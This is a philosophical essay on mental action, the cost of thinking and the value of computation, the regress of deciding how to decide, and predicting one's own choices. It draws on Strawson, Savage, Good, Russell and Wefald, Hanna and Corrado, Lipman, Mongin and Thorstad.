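Thinking seems a better candidate for action than believing, since it is at least an activity. In *Mental Action*, Antonia Peacocke says that even judging, which happens at a single moment, may be an action. But she also reports the British philosopher Galen Strawson's 2003 discussion of "mental ballistics", in which he argued that the most we do when we think is set our minds to a topic and wait for thoughts to come. If I try to remember a school friend's name, for example, I can ask myself the question and picture the classroom, but then the name either comes to me or doesn't.

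This is a fair description of remembering a name, and ordinary mind-wandering involves even less control. In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger (2017) regards mental action as rare. He distinguishes it from mental behaviour, which may serve some purpose but has no conscious goal, and proposes that a person controls her thinking only if she can stop it. While daydreaming she usually can't, because she hasn't noticed that she is daydreaming.

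Peacocke defends a larger role for mental action. On her account, to do something intentionally is to act on an idea of what one is doing. That idea guides what happens and sets a standard for success. Someone tracing a picture notices that her pen has left the line and brings it back. Someone silently reciting the Pledge of Allegiance notices a wrong word and corrects it. Someone who needs an adjective for a word game may think of several nouns, reject them, and keep going until she gets "squishy". She controlled the search even though she didn't choose "squishy" in advance.

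Strawson could reply that each word still just arrived, and so did the thought that a noun wouldn't do. That is true, but if it shows that she did nothing, the same reasoning counts against bodily action too. A tennis player doesn't choose each muscle contraction, yet we still credit her with the serve. Strawson's point is strongest when applied to the moment a new thought arrives, and weaker when applied to a long calculation in which a person keeps checking the thoughts that arrive against what she wants.

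Even a skilled thinker can't choose every thought in advance. A woman working out 17 times 24 can intend to find the product, but she can't intend to think "the answer is 408" before that thought has occurred to her, because the intention would already contain it. Once she has the thought, she can choose to repeat it or dwell on it. Peacocke makes the general point in *How to Think Several Thoughts at Once* that the thought that carries out an intention is usually more specific than the intention.

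Peacocke adds two restrictions. I cannot even intend to judge that 60 divided by 3 is 10, because I know that judging something commits me to its truth, and I know that this is false. I can intend not to think about a polar bear, but I will fail, because while I act on that intention, I think of what I am doing as *not thinking about a polar bear*, which is a way of thinking about one. I might stop thinking about the bear by doing a crossword, if I become interested enough to forget why I started it.

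Deciding raises the same problem more seriously, because we hold people responsible for their decisions. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, gives the example of the basketball player Magic Johnson, who decided not to take an open shot near the end of a game in the 1987 NBA Finals. Four seconds later he made a hook shot from closer in. An intention to make the hook shot guided his arm, but he had no prior intention to decide against the first shot. If he had, he would have had nothing left to decide. He could only have intended beforehand to decide what to do, which did not direct him towards either choice.

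Strawson concludes that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, in which our reasons produce a result and we mistake this for doing something. Shepherd resists this by pointing to the deliberation that leads up to a decision. Deliberating is a skill that a person exercises by directing her attention, which can reveal features of an option she had overlooked and change what she prefers. Shepherd thinks this skill and the attention involved in deciding itself give a person control over what she decides. This account is plausible for someone who weighs a job offer for a week. It is harder to apply to Johnson, who had six seconds on the clock, though trained attention may let an expert notice a good deal in that time.

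### Talking to oneself

A lot of thinking takes place in words. Plato described thinking as the soul's conversation with itself, and some philosophers now take this literally. Frankfort, in *A new argument for ‘Thinking-as-Speaking’*, holds that sometimes thinking a thought and saying something silently to oneself are the same event. If I tell myself "I'll finish the washing up tomorrow", I make a promise, and if I tell myself "Hurry up!", I give an order. These are speech acts in Austin's sense, although nobody else hears them. A phrase that just pops into my head is not a speech act, because I am not doing anything with it.

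Why would anyone need to tell herself what she already thinks? Frankfort discusses two answers. Bart Geurts says that talking to oneself creates commitments, so a person who tells herself it is sunny is committed to acting accordingly, for example by putting on sunscreen. Felicity Deamer objects that this doesn't fit cases where we ask ourselves questions or complain to ourselves about the state of the train, and suggests that we often talk to ourselves to find out what we think.

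Frankfort goes further and argues that the thought does not exist in finished form before we say it. What a speaker means depends on both her words and the force with which she uses them, for example as a promise or a guess. These come together only as she speaks, so no earlier state of mind can have had exactly the same content, and in such cases the thought is the act of saying it. This would explain why a person can't intend a thought in full detail beforehand, but starts with a rough sense of what she is trying to say and finds the thought by saying it.

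The argument shows at most that nothing earlier matched the sentence exactly. A man who says to himself "I'll leave at half past ten" may have decided on the time a moment before, when he pictured the station clock, and the words may only have made his decision more precise or more firm. The argument also does not cover thinking without words, such as imagining how a sofa would look by the window.

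When thinking is speaking to oneself, we can ask about its effects as we would about any other utterance. Telling myself "Hurry up!" may get me out of the door, and "I'm such an idiot!" may ruin my afternoon. Lying to oneself is harder than lying to others. The harbour master can exaggerate the danger to the skippers because they don't know the real odds. He can keep telling himself "A storm is certain", but he has already seen the forecast, so he would have to be as forgetful as a Credamite to believe it.

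## The price of thinking, from 1954

A person who can direct her thinking has to decide how much to think. Adding up a restaurant bill again may catch a mistake, but it takes a minute, and her friends are waiting. The standard theory of rational choice could not help her decide, because it assumed that thinking took no time or effort.

### The man who knows every digit of π

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, gave that theory its classic form. Savage's idealised person lists the states the world might be in, the acts open to him, and the consequence of each act in each state. In one example, a man takes over making an omelette from his wife, who has broken five good eggs into a bowl. The sixth egg may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to inspect it, which leaves him with a saucer to wash.

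Savage's theory therefore accounts for what a person gives up to get evidence, but it treats working out which of the three acts is best as effortless. Savage accepted that a perfectly logical person can't be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can settle, such as the ten-thousandth digit of π.

Savage knew that nobody is like this. He wrote that following the proverb "Look before you leap" to its extreme would mean choosing now, in every detail, a single policy for the rest of one's life. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. They have to isolate a small problem and apply the theory to that. He could give no complete rules for choosing the small problem, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. So a person has to decide how much to think about before the theory can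 help him.

In the mid-1950s the American economist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of choice should start from the limits of real people, who lack the knowledge and computing power that economists attributed to them. He argued that people manage by *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets a standard they consider good enough. A woman selling her house might accept the first offer above £200,000, without estimating what every other buyer in the county would pay. If no such offer comes, she lowers her standard.

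This is a better description of how people sell houses, and it gives the seller a rule for when to stop looking. But it doesn't establish whether £200,000 was a sensible figure. To defend the figure, she would have to consider how much a better offer would be worth to her and how much it would cost to wait for one, which means weighing the benefits of further search against its costs.

### Why free evidence never hurts

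In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a puzzle about betting on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor can work out the horse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and everything else he knows. Each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it, so Ayer asked why the bettor should rely on the second one.

The British statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a three-page note. He proved that looking at more evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice, as long as looking takes no time, money or other resources. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the note.

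Suppose a woman can keep her current electricity tariff, which is worth 50 points to her, or switch to a new one. The new one is worth 60 if it suits the way she uses electricity and 40 if it doesn't, and she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it will.

> Keep: 50
>
> Switch: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48

If she has to choose now, she should keep the old tariff. But suppose she can first find out for free whether the new one suits her. She will then switch and get 60 if it does, or stay and get 50 if it doesn't.

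> Find out, then choose: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54

Good's proof generalises this sum. For each act *j* and each possible result *k* of looking, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of that result times the expected value of the act given that result. Then

Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *f*(*j*, *k*)

On the left, she learns the result first and picks the best act for each one, while on the right she must pick one act before knowing the result. The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she can still do what she would have done without looking. It is larger unless one act is best whatever she finds.

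Others had seen this before Good. Torsell notes that Savage's book contains a proof, that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey left another in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The theorem concerns averages, so a piece of evidence can still mislead her into the worse choice. It also assumes that looking doesn't change what she is looking at, so it doesn't cover asking a touchy friend whether he is offended, which might itself offend him. And it assumes that she will respond sensibly to what she finds. If she sells all her shares at any bad news, for example, she may do better not to read the financial pages.

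The cost of looking includes anything she minds about it, such as distress at the answer. Clifford's shipowner, for example, would have had no reason to avoid a free survey if he had cared only about whether to send the ship. He avoided one because he would have minded knowing the result, which would have kept him from sending the ship with a clear conscience.

Good's theorem was about gathering evidence, but thinking often means using evidence one already has. Suppose the woman has a year's electricity bills and could work out from them whether the new tariff suits her. Savage's ideal person would already know the answer, but the woman is as uncertain about a sum she hasn't done as about an experiment she hasn't run. Good took a step towards treating calculation and experiment alike when he argued that consulting one's own records is an observation, so that his theorem justifies doing it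 "provided that the cost is negligible". Savage doubted that there could be a truly formal theory of how probable an unproved piece of mathematics is, and anyone who puts a value on a calculation before doing it has to do so without such a theory.

### When thinking costs something

Good soon turned to cases where thinking takes a significant amount of time or effort. In 1968 he suggested that a chess program could decide which lines of play to examine by estimating how much examining each one was likely to improve its move. He later introduced the term *Type II rationality*. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) explains this as deciding optimally what to think about before acting. An agent rational in this sense may choose a worse move than it could have found, because finding the better one would have taken more time or effort than the improvement was worth.

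The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the late 1980s, and in 1991 they defined the *value of computation*. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) puts their definition, it is the expected improvement in a decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. If the thinker will do only one more computation *c* before acting, the formula is:

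VOC(*c*) = E[value of the best option after *c*] − value of the best option now − cost of *c*

Stopping has a value of zero, so the thinker should continue only while some computation has a value above zero. For the woman with the electricity bills, doing the sum raises the expected result from 50 to 54, so she should do it only if she minds an evening of arithmetic less than she values the extra 4.

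> If it costs 1: 54 − 50 − 1 = 3
>
> If it costs 5: 54 − 50 − 5 = −1

In the first case she should get the bills out. In the second she should leave them in the drawer and keep her old tariff, although she knows that the bills would show whether she is on the wrong tariff and that there is a 40 per cent chance she is.

The formula assigns no value to a thought that could not change her choice. If the new tariff were worth 49 at best, working out its exact value would gain her nothing, however unsure of it she was. Thinking also gains little when two options are nearly the same, as with two similar sofas. Suppose the new tariff were worth either 50.5 or 49.5, with equal chances. She would have no idea which tariff was better, but finding out would gain her only a quarter of a point on average.

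A consequentialist who thinks knowledge is good in itself will object that the woman also gains an accurate belief about her electricity use. The formula can include this benefit if she adds points for it. Without those points, thought counts in the formula only as a means to better choices.

### Two steps that help only together

The one-step formula can go badly wrong when one step would achieve nothing but two would achieve a lot. Suppose the new tariff suits the woman only if she uses little electricity by day and little by night. Each condition has a 50% chance of being true, and she has to work them out separately, at a cost of 1 each. The new tariff is worth 60 if both are true and 38 otherwise.

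She first considers calculating the daytime figures. If they are bad, she should keep the old tariff. If they are good, the new tariff is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 38 = 49 on average, which is still less than 50. She would keep the old tariff either way, so the calculation, taken by itself, has a value of −1. The same is true of the night-time figures, so if she judges one step at a time, she does neither calculation.

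But suppose she plans to do the daytime sum first, and the night-time one only if the first comes out well. A quarter of the time she gets a tariff worth 60 instead of 50, for an average gain of 2.5. She always pays for the first sum and half the time also pays for the second, for an average cost of 1.5. The plan is worth 1 on average, so she should do the first sum even though it looks worthless by itself.

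Russell and Wefald admitted in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that treating each step as if it were the last is "untenable in general". The assumption can still work well in practice. Their Othello program relied on it and soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard way of looking ahead in games, while examining far fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the short-sighted test favors a further step, the best possible policy would also take one. But the test often leads to stopping too early. They proposed a "blinkered" policy, which takes into account any number of further steps as long as they all concern the same option. This would solve the problem for the woman with the tariffs, since both her sums are about the new tariff. In a simulated choice among 25 options, the blinkered policy did better than every other method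 they compared it with. The short-sighted policy soon got stuck because no single step could change its choice.

The blinkered policy can also lead her to overlook the better option. Suppose option A is worth 60 or 40 with equal chances, and option B is worth 49 or 29 with equal chances. If she learns only that A is bad, she will stay with it, since 40 is still better than B's average of 39. If she learns only that B is good, she will also stay with A, whose average is 50. She would switch only if she learned both facts, but the blinkered policy doesn't account for the value of examining both options.

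Hay and colleagues found a case in which it can be right to spend more on making a decision than the decision is worth. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A computer can simulate the second option repeatedly, for a small fee each time. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the second option is better, and each failure halves them, so one success and one failure return the odds to where they started. If a simulation was worth its fee at the beginning, it is worth the fee again now, because the money already spent is gone either way. A long enough run of alternating results would therefore use up more than the decision was ever worth, even though each simulation was justified. Such runs are rare, and the best policy eventually stops with probability one.

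They tested their ideas by modifying Pachi, a strong program that plays the board game Go by simulating the rest of the game thousands of times before each move. Their version stopped when another simulation seemed unlikely to be worth the computing time, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations allowed per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against a version that used the standard method. Saving simulations helped most when the allowance was moderate. With too few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, a few extra simulations later in the game made little difference.

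All these methods have to estimate what a thought is worth. Horvitz and Breese pointed out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990) that time spent estimating is no longer available for the problem itself.

### Deciding as stopping

People also have to stop thinking before they are sure, and some philosophers believe that this is what a person does when she makes a difficult choice. On this account, an easy decision needs no special act, because she thinks until one option is clearly better and the intention follows by itself, much as Strawson said. A choice is difficult when she has to stop while she is still unsure. She then deliberately stops thinking and settles the matter, and ends up with the option that seems better at that moment.

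This fits Magic Johnson's decision not to shoot, since an intention to decide now doesn't favour either choice. Someone choosing between two jobs can have the same intention the day before the deadline. She isn't trying to form a particular intention for the benefit of having it, so this also avoids the difficulty in Kavka's toxin puzzle.

On this account, she makes two evaluations. She compares the jobs, and she also weighs the benefit of being surer against the reasons to stop deliberating, such as the deadline or the work she is neglecting. The reasons for either job are supposed to affect the second evaluation only insofar as they leave her uncertain. The account also explains why difficult choices feel like an effort. To stop, she has to resist her continuing wish to be surer.

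But the two evaluations are hard to separate, because the value of further thought depends on how much better the other job might be, and she can't estimate that without considering the jobs themselves. If she is certain that they are about equally good, she has almost no reason to keep thinking, even if she has no idea which is better. If neither job is ahead when she stops, she may also be left without a decision.

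Stopping thinking is more plausibly something we do than reaching a conclusion is, and Metzinger made the ability to stop his test of whether a person controls her thinking at all. Strawson could still say that the feeling that it is time to stop just arrives, like any other thought, and it probably often does.

### Thoughts that leave the world unchanged

A program can also learn by trial and error when to think. In *reinforcement learning*, a program follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, and training adjusts the policy towards whatever earns more reward. When developers train language models this way on mathematical problems, the models learn to write long passages of working before they answer. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, for example, had the model put its working between two markers and rewarded correctness only in the text after them.

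In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked why training for reward would ever favour such working. They started from the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each action, and a discount factor γ, which makes rewards worth less the later they come.

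Their *thought MDP* adds a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step the agent either acts or thinks. Acting may change the environment and earn a reward, but it leaves the thought state the same. Thinking changes only the thought state and earns nothing, so it delays any later reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step of thinking reduces the value of everything that follows by a tenth.

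Hanna and Corrado assume that no reward is negative, because an agent facing a penalty could learn to think just to delay the penalty. They also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a board game but not for driving a car.

They then prove that the best possible policy never thinks. Suppose a policy thinks twice and then turns left. A policy that turned left immediately would get the same reward two steps sooner. Like Savage's ideal person, an agent with the best policy has no use for thinking because it already does the right thing.

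Thinking can pay only for an agent whose policy is still imperfect. When training improves the policy, it replaces an action with a thought if

γ × (value after the thought) > value of the best action now

where both values assume that the agent will otherwise carry on with its present policy. Suppose the best action now is worth 0.50. A thought that leads to a state worth 0.60 is worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so the agent should think. A thought that leads to a state worth 0.55 is worth only 0.495, so it should act. The agent goes on thinking until the next improvement no longer makes up for the delay. This is the value of computation again, except that the cost is a share of what the agent stands to gain, where the woman with the electricity bills faced a fixed charge.

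The condition also requires the agent to behave better in one thought state than in another before it has learned to think. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. At first, the agent always walks left in its first thought state and right in its second. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch to the second thought state and then walk to the reward. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is near the reward. After ten, it walks right from anywhere without thinking.

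To test whether language models meet the condition, they asked eleven fairly small ones to add five four-digit numbers. No model got more than about 7 per cent right without working, while scores with working ranged from 28.5 to 96.1 per cent. But the experimenters supplied the working by writing the correct partial sums into the prompt, so only one addition remained. The test shows that good intermediate steps make a right answer more likely, but not that these models would have found the steps on their own.

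Their other experiment did require the agent to produce its own thoughts. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained it to imitate a demonstrator that would either output A and head for the bottom right corner or output B and head for the top left, switching between the two at random. Then they rewarded it only for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left.

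The agent learned this much faster when it could use the letters than when the experimenters blocked them. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing, with or without letters. One trained agent would output A, go to the bottom right, output B, and go to the top left. The letters triggered behaviour it had already learned, roughly as "Hurry up!" does for someone who is late.

Hanna and Corrado were surprised that the agent with the earlier training but no letters learned the task at all. It used its own movements as cues. After two or three moves down in a row, it tended to keep going towards the bottom right corner, much as it would have after an A.

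## The regress of deciding how to decide, 1975 to 2022

A person can use the value of a computation to decide whether to think further, but estimating that value also takes thought. In 1967 Savage asked whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The possible paradox is a regress. Suppose a choice is rational only if a person makes it by the best method. Picking a method is also a choice, so the person needs the best method of picking methods, then the best method of picking that method, and so on.

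### Charging for the estimate

The woman with the electricity bills can keep her tariff, which is worth 50, or do the sum that raises the expected result to 54. Suppose she doesn't know how long the sum will take, and there is an equal chance that her bills are in order or in a mess. The effort of doing the sum takes 1 off the result if they are in order and 9 if they are in a mess. She could look in the drawer first, which takes off 1, and do the sum only if the bills are in order. Deciding whether to look takes off another 0.6.

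> Keep the tariff: 50
>
> Do the sum: 54 − 5 = 49
>
> Look in the drawer first: 0.5 × (54 − 1) + 0.5 × 50 − 1 = 50.5
>
> Work out whether to look, then look: 50.5 − 0.6 = 49.9

According to the first two lines, she should leave the bills alone. According to the third, she should look in the drawer, but once she counts the effort of working that out, she would have done better to keep her tariff and think no more about it. Her best course is to look in the drawer without first asking whether she should. But she can't know this without doing the calculation, and the effort of doing it outweighs the gain from looking. A fifth line would also have to include the effort of working out the fourth.

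The regress causes two problems. If someone has to finish deciding how to decide before she acts, she will never act. Even if nobody has to go through all the steps, each one may overturn the one before, so it is unclear what she ought to do.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that if an act is intelligent only when intelligent planning comes before it, then the planning needs planning too, and nobody could ever do anything intelligent. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), Mongin replies that an infinite series isn't absurd in itself. Game theorists often assume that every player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end, and they can restate this assumption without mentioning infinity. Mongin calls a regress harmless if every level beyond some point gives the same decision.

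This helps with the second problem but less with the first, because planning takes time and knowing the rules does not. Mongin suggests that the stages might get progressively shorter. If the first took a minute and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them together would take two minutes. But the twentieth would last about a ten-thousandth of a second, and people can't think that fast. So Ryle seems right that some intelligent acts, such as catching a ball, must happen without planning.

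### A firm that never settles on a method

The second problem matters to economists, who usually assume that people and firms *optimise*, meaning that they choose the best available option. Mongin credits the American economist Sidney Winter with first raising the problem in 1975, when Winter wrote of an "optimization which takes account of its own cost". Mongin and Bernard Walliser formalised the problem in 1988, and Mongin later gave a simpler version about a firm.

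Suppose the firm makes chairs, and its most profitable output is 300 when wages are low, 200 when they are average and 100 when they are high. Its best rule is a table with those three entries. The firm has to pay programmers to work out the table, and rules with more entries cost more. If wages are low today, the firm would save money with the one-entry rule "always make 300". But to know which one-entry rule suits which wage, it needs a second three-entry table, which it also has to pay for. Once it counts this cost, it would do better with a one-entry rule for choosing the one-entry rule, and so on. Mongin proves that when rules with more entries cost more, the series never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage.

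If all one-line rules cost the same, the firm makes 300 chairs at every level, and only its method keeps changing. If their costs differ, the output can change too. Mongin acknowledges that the result depends on his assumptions, including that the same wage affects the costs at every level. He offers it as an argument rather than an impossibility theorem.

An economist might reply that nobody thinks at the tenth level, so the costs there don't matter. Mongin answers that people who stop at the ninth level may not be optimising, in which case the economist has given up his own theory. Another reply is that every principle of choice leads to a regress, so it is unfair to single out optimising. Mongin points out that a firm could optimise up to the third level and then stick with what it has. This routine settles down immediately, but so does "always make 200 chairs", and Mongin admits that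 stable routines may be grossly inefficient.

### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argued that economists can describe a person with limited abilities as choosing the best method of deciding, without contradiction. In his example, a man can take $100 or the amount given by a complicated formula. The formula might pay nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The man can see the number but can't tell whether it is prime. Lipman represents this by letting the man treat logical impossibilities as possible, such as a number being prime when it isn't. When the man thinks, he rules some of these out.

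He now has a third option, which is to try to work out the answer. But he may not know whether his calculator can handle the number, so he has new uncertainty and new ways to resolve it, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman asked whether the list of options ever becomes complete. It would then contain every way of resolving the man's uncertainty about anything on it, including the ways of thinking. If U(*O*) is the uncertainty that comes with a list of options *O*, and D gives all the ways of acting or thinking open to someone with that uncertainty, a complete list is a *fixed point*:

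*O* = D(U(*O*))

Adding one level for each whole number is generally not enough. A plan might use a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, without end, and such a plan belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore adds a level beyond all the finite ones and carries on from there. He proves that if the series is long enough, it reaches a point where nothing new appears. He makes three main assumptions:

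- Adding an option to the list doesn't change how the man sees the options already on it.
- No single calculation draws on too many levels of uncertainty at once. The limit can be enormous, even infinite, but with no limit at all there would be too many possible calculations for any list to be complete.
- Once the list is complete, he takes whatever looks best to him.

The ordinary infinite series is enough if he can take only a limited number of steps, and if each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on a limited number of levels.

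The man never goes through these levels. The economist does, in order to describe him, and the proof shows that the description can be complete. The third assumption gets the man to act. Lipman defends it by asking why anyone would not choose what he thinks is best. This is hard to deny, but it makes the method "optimal" only in the chooser's own view. A woman who never opens the drawer because she thinks it would waste her time has chosen the optimal method in this sense, even if the bills would have saved her a lot of money.

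The proof doesn't produce the list either, or explain why the options look to her as they do. Lipman considered this a difficult problem, because the way someone presents the options can affect how they look. A person choosing among 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the second is better than the first, but may not notice the better one if it is in row 20,000. He also observed that no method on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

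### Judging the program from outside

Stuart Russell, who had helped to define the value of computation, and Devika Subramanian didn't require the agent to judge its own thinking. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they asked which of all the programs a given machine can run gets the best results on average in a given kind of environment. An agent running that program is *bounded optimal*. If V is the expected value of running program *l* on machine M in environments E, then

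best program = the *l* that maximises V(*l*, M, E)

One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters as they pass on a conveyor belt. Suppose one program reads 80 per cent of postcodes correctly in one second, and another reads 95 per cent correctly in three seconds. If the machine has two seconds per letter, the first program is better, although it never considers whether to take a longer look at a smudged 7. A program that did consider this might be better still, but the time it spent considering would count against it. That time goes into the same total as the time spent reading, so there is no further level at which to add it.

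The difficulty passes to the programmer, who may have to search for a long time to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, given a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would do at least as well on sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine.

A machine can deal with an unknown deadline without estimating how long to think. It runs a program that takes one second, then one that takes two, then four, then eight, and keeps the latest answer. If somebody interrupts it after 14 seconds, it has the answer from the four-second program. At any interruption after the first second, the last completed program took at least a quarter of the time so far, so a machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted time. That is a large increase in speed to require, but it is fixed, while the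 regress of deciding how to decide has no limit.

For the woman with the bills, bounded optimality means that some habit of dealing with them is best for her, whether or not anyone knows which. This gives her a criterion for judging habits but no procedure for finding the best one.

### A machine that can rewrite its own search

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which judges its own thinking, but at a single level. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, another program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its goal, its environment and its own hardware and software. The second program looks for a proof that making a particular change to the machine's code now would have a higher expected value than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may include replacing the proof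 search.

Continuing to search includes the possibility of finding a better change later. A proof that the machine should change now therefore already covers all those later changes and the time needed to find them. In the woman's case, this would mean comparing "look in the drawer now" with "go on thinking about whether to look", where the second option includes everything she might go on to think and the time and effort that would take.

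If the axioms are true and the rules of proof are sound, Schmidhuber can prove that the machine never makes a change when waiting would have been better on average, but not that it will ever make one. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine may have to pass over a real improvement because it can't prove the change is an improvement. Other proofs may exist but take a century to find. No proof justifies the searching the machine does before its first change, either. The designer decides how much time it spends on that search, and the machine can correct a bad choice only after it has found a proof.

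### When it is rational to stop

In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin asked what makes it rational to stop deliberating, as people do in daily life after finitely many steps. He answered that a person can justifiably stop once further thought about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the acts open to her.

She doesn't have to prove that stopping is best, which is the demand that starts the regress. In the tariff example, looking in the drawer is worth 50.5 and keeping the tariff is worth 50. That difference isn't obvious, so she does nothing wrong by keeping her tariff, even though looking would have been slightly better. If she were buying a house after one short visit, it would be obvious that she should think a little longer.

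This depends on her being able to see, without deliberating, whether further thought has an obvious advantage. If she had to decide that, she would be back in the regress. People do seem to make such judgements without deciding to, much as Strawson thought that most thoughts simply arrive. But the judgements can be wrong. A gambler on a losing streak may see nothing to gain by thinking before he doubles his stake, and most of us would hesitate to call him rational.

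### Good thinking and bad choices

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses the regress and a companion problem, *rational irrationality*. A woman booking a hotel for a conference decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. She rejects an excellent hotel at $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Her method was sensible because it saved her an evening of comparing hotels, but if someone showed her the two hotels side by side, she would probably change her booking. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad wants to avoid this paradox and considers three ways to do so.

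One option is to weaken the standard of rationality, so that an act is rational if its results are good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defended such a view with the example of a woman who asks a satisfactory price for her house, although she could get more with no delay or risk. Thorstad thinks that she is turning down free money, which she could give to charity if she didn't want it. Simon's house seller had a better reason to settle for less, because waiting for a higher offer would have cost her something. Thorstad adds that people in experiments on judgement often take back their answers when they learn of their mistakes, which they would not need to do if "good enough" were the standard.

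Another way is to count an act as rational if good deliberation led to it. Simon took this view in 1976, when he called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view the hotel booking is rational because the method was. Thorstad objects with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy of checking will miss some wrong answers. If good deliberation makes whatever results from it rational, the answer "10 cents" is rational, and so is the hasty reasoning behind it. Thorstad thinks the answer was irrational even though the policy was rational.

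He therefore prefers to judge each thing separately, against its own alternatives. The booking is rational only if no other booking had a higher expected value, and the method of choosing it is rational only if no other method did, once the time and effort of thinking are counted. The woman's choice of hotel was irrational although her method was rational, and this is no paradox because the two verdicts are about different things. The same reasoning applies in Greaves's global consequentialism to the honest man whose character is right but whose act is wrong.

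Thorstad also thinks philosophers should pay more attention to how people deliberate. He imagines a mother who has to think about feeding and educating her children and keeping the lights on, and who gives little thought to a loan. She borrows too much, and her family is evicted. Some people believe society owes a home only to those who did not lose theirs through an irrational choice. They would have to say whether they mean her choice of loan, which was irrational, or her choice of what to think about, which was not.

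Thorstad deals with the regress in the same way. The woman with the bills faces one problem about which tariff to choose, another about whether to do the sum, and perhaps a third about whether to consider doing it. Each problem can have a best answer without a fixed point to reconcile them. Most of the higher problems never come up, because people can't act on twelfth-order considerations, and the best twelfth-order deliberation may be none. At the lower levels, people can often go by feelings, such as a sense of difficulty or doubt, without reasoning about their own reasoning. Some evidence for this comes from the bat-and-ball puzzle, where many people who get it wrong show signs of doubting their answer.

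This explains how someone else could grade her choices, but it doesn't tell her when to stop. Grading the act also raises a problem. Suppose a sum based on her bills would show that the new tariff suits her, but doing it costs 5, so she rationally skips it and keeps her old tariff. Whether keeping it was irrational depends on what "expected value" includes. If it includes everything her evidence implies, as in Savage's theory, then she was irrational, because switching was worth 60. But she could have avoided this only by doing a sum that wasn't worth doing, or by switching on a hunch. By the same standard, everyone who bets wrongly on the ten-thousandth digit of π is irrational. "Irrational" then means only that something better was available, which is a weak criticism.

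If expected value includes only what she has already worked out, keeping the tariff was rational. But then how much she thought partly determines whether her act was rational, and Thorstad wanted to keep those questions separate. The hotel booking might also be rational, since the traveller never weighed the extra mile against the $50 she would have saved.

Thorstad's reason for keeping the harsher verdict is that the evicted family can blame the mother for taking the loan, and she would be blameworthy only if she had acted irrationally. But if she gave the loan all the attention she could sensibly spare, it is hard to say what they would be blaming her for, though they may well wish she had not signed. The verdict on the act is more useful when the act can still be changed, as when the traveller can cancel her booking, but it could not have helped her choose.

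## Predicting one's own choice, from 1977

Deliberation can also refer to itself through a person's beliefs about what she will decide. A woman deciding whether to go to a party may know that she has turned down the last nine. Her sister would say there is an 80 per cent chance that she stays at home. It is less clear whether the woman can believe the same thing while she is still deciding.

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that a person deciding what to do can't assign probabilities to her own options. He thought almost anyone would find it "absurd" to suppose that people have probabilities for things they control and can do as they please. Isaac Levi came to agree, and his slogan for the thesis was that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz separates two versions. The weak thesis is that a person who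 is choosing can't be certain which option she will take, and the strong thesis is that she can't give her options any probabilities at all.

The weak thesis is easier to accept. If the woman is already certain that she will stay at home, it is hard to see what she is still deliberating about. The same question arises for a computer program that can prove theorems about its own choice. The strong thesis is more surprising because she is uncertain what she will do, and people ordinarily express uncertainty with probabilities.

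### Betting on oneself

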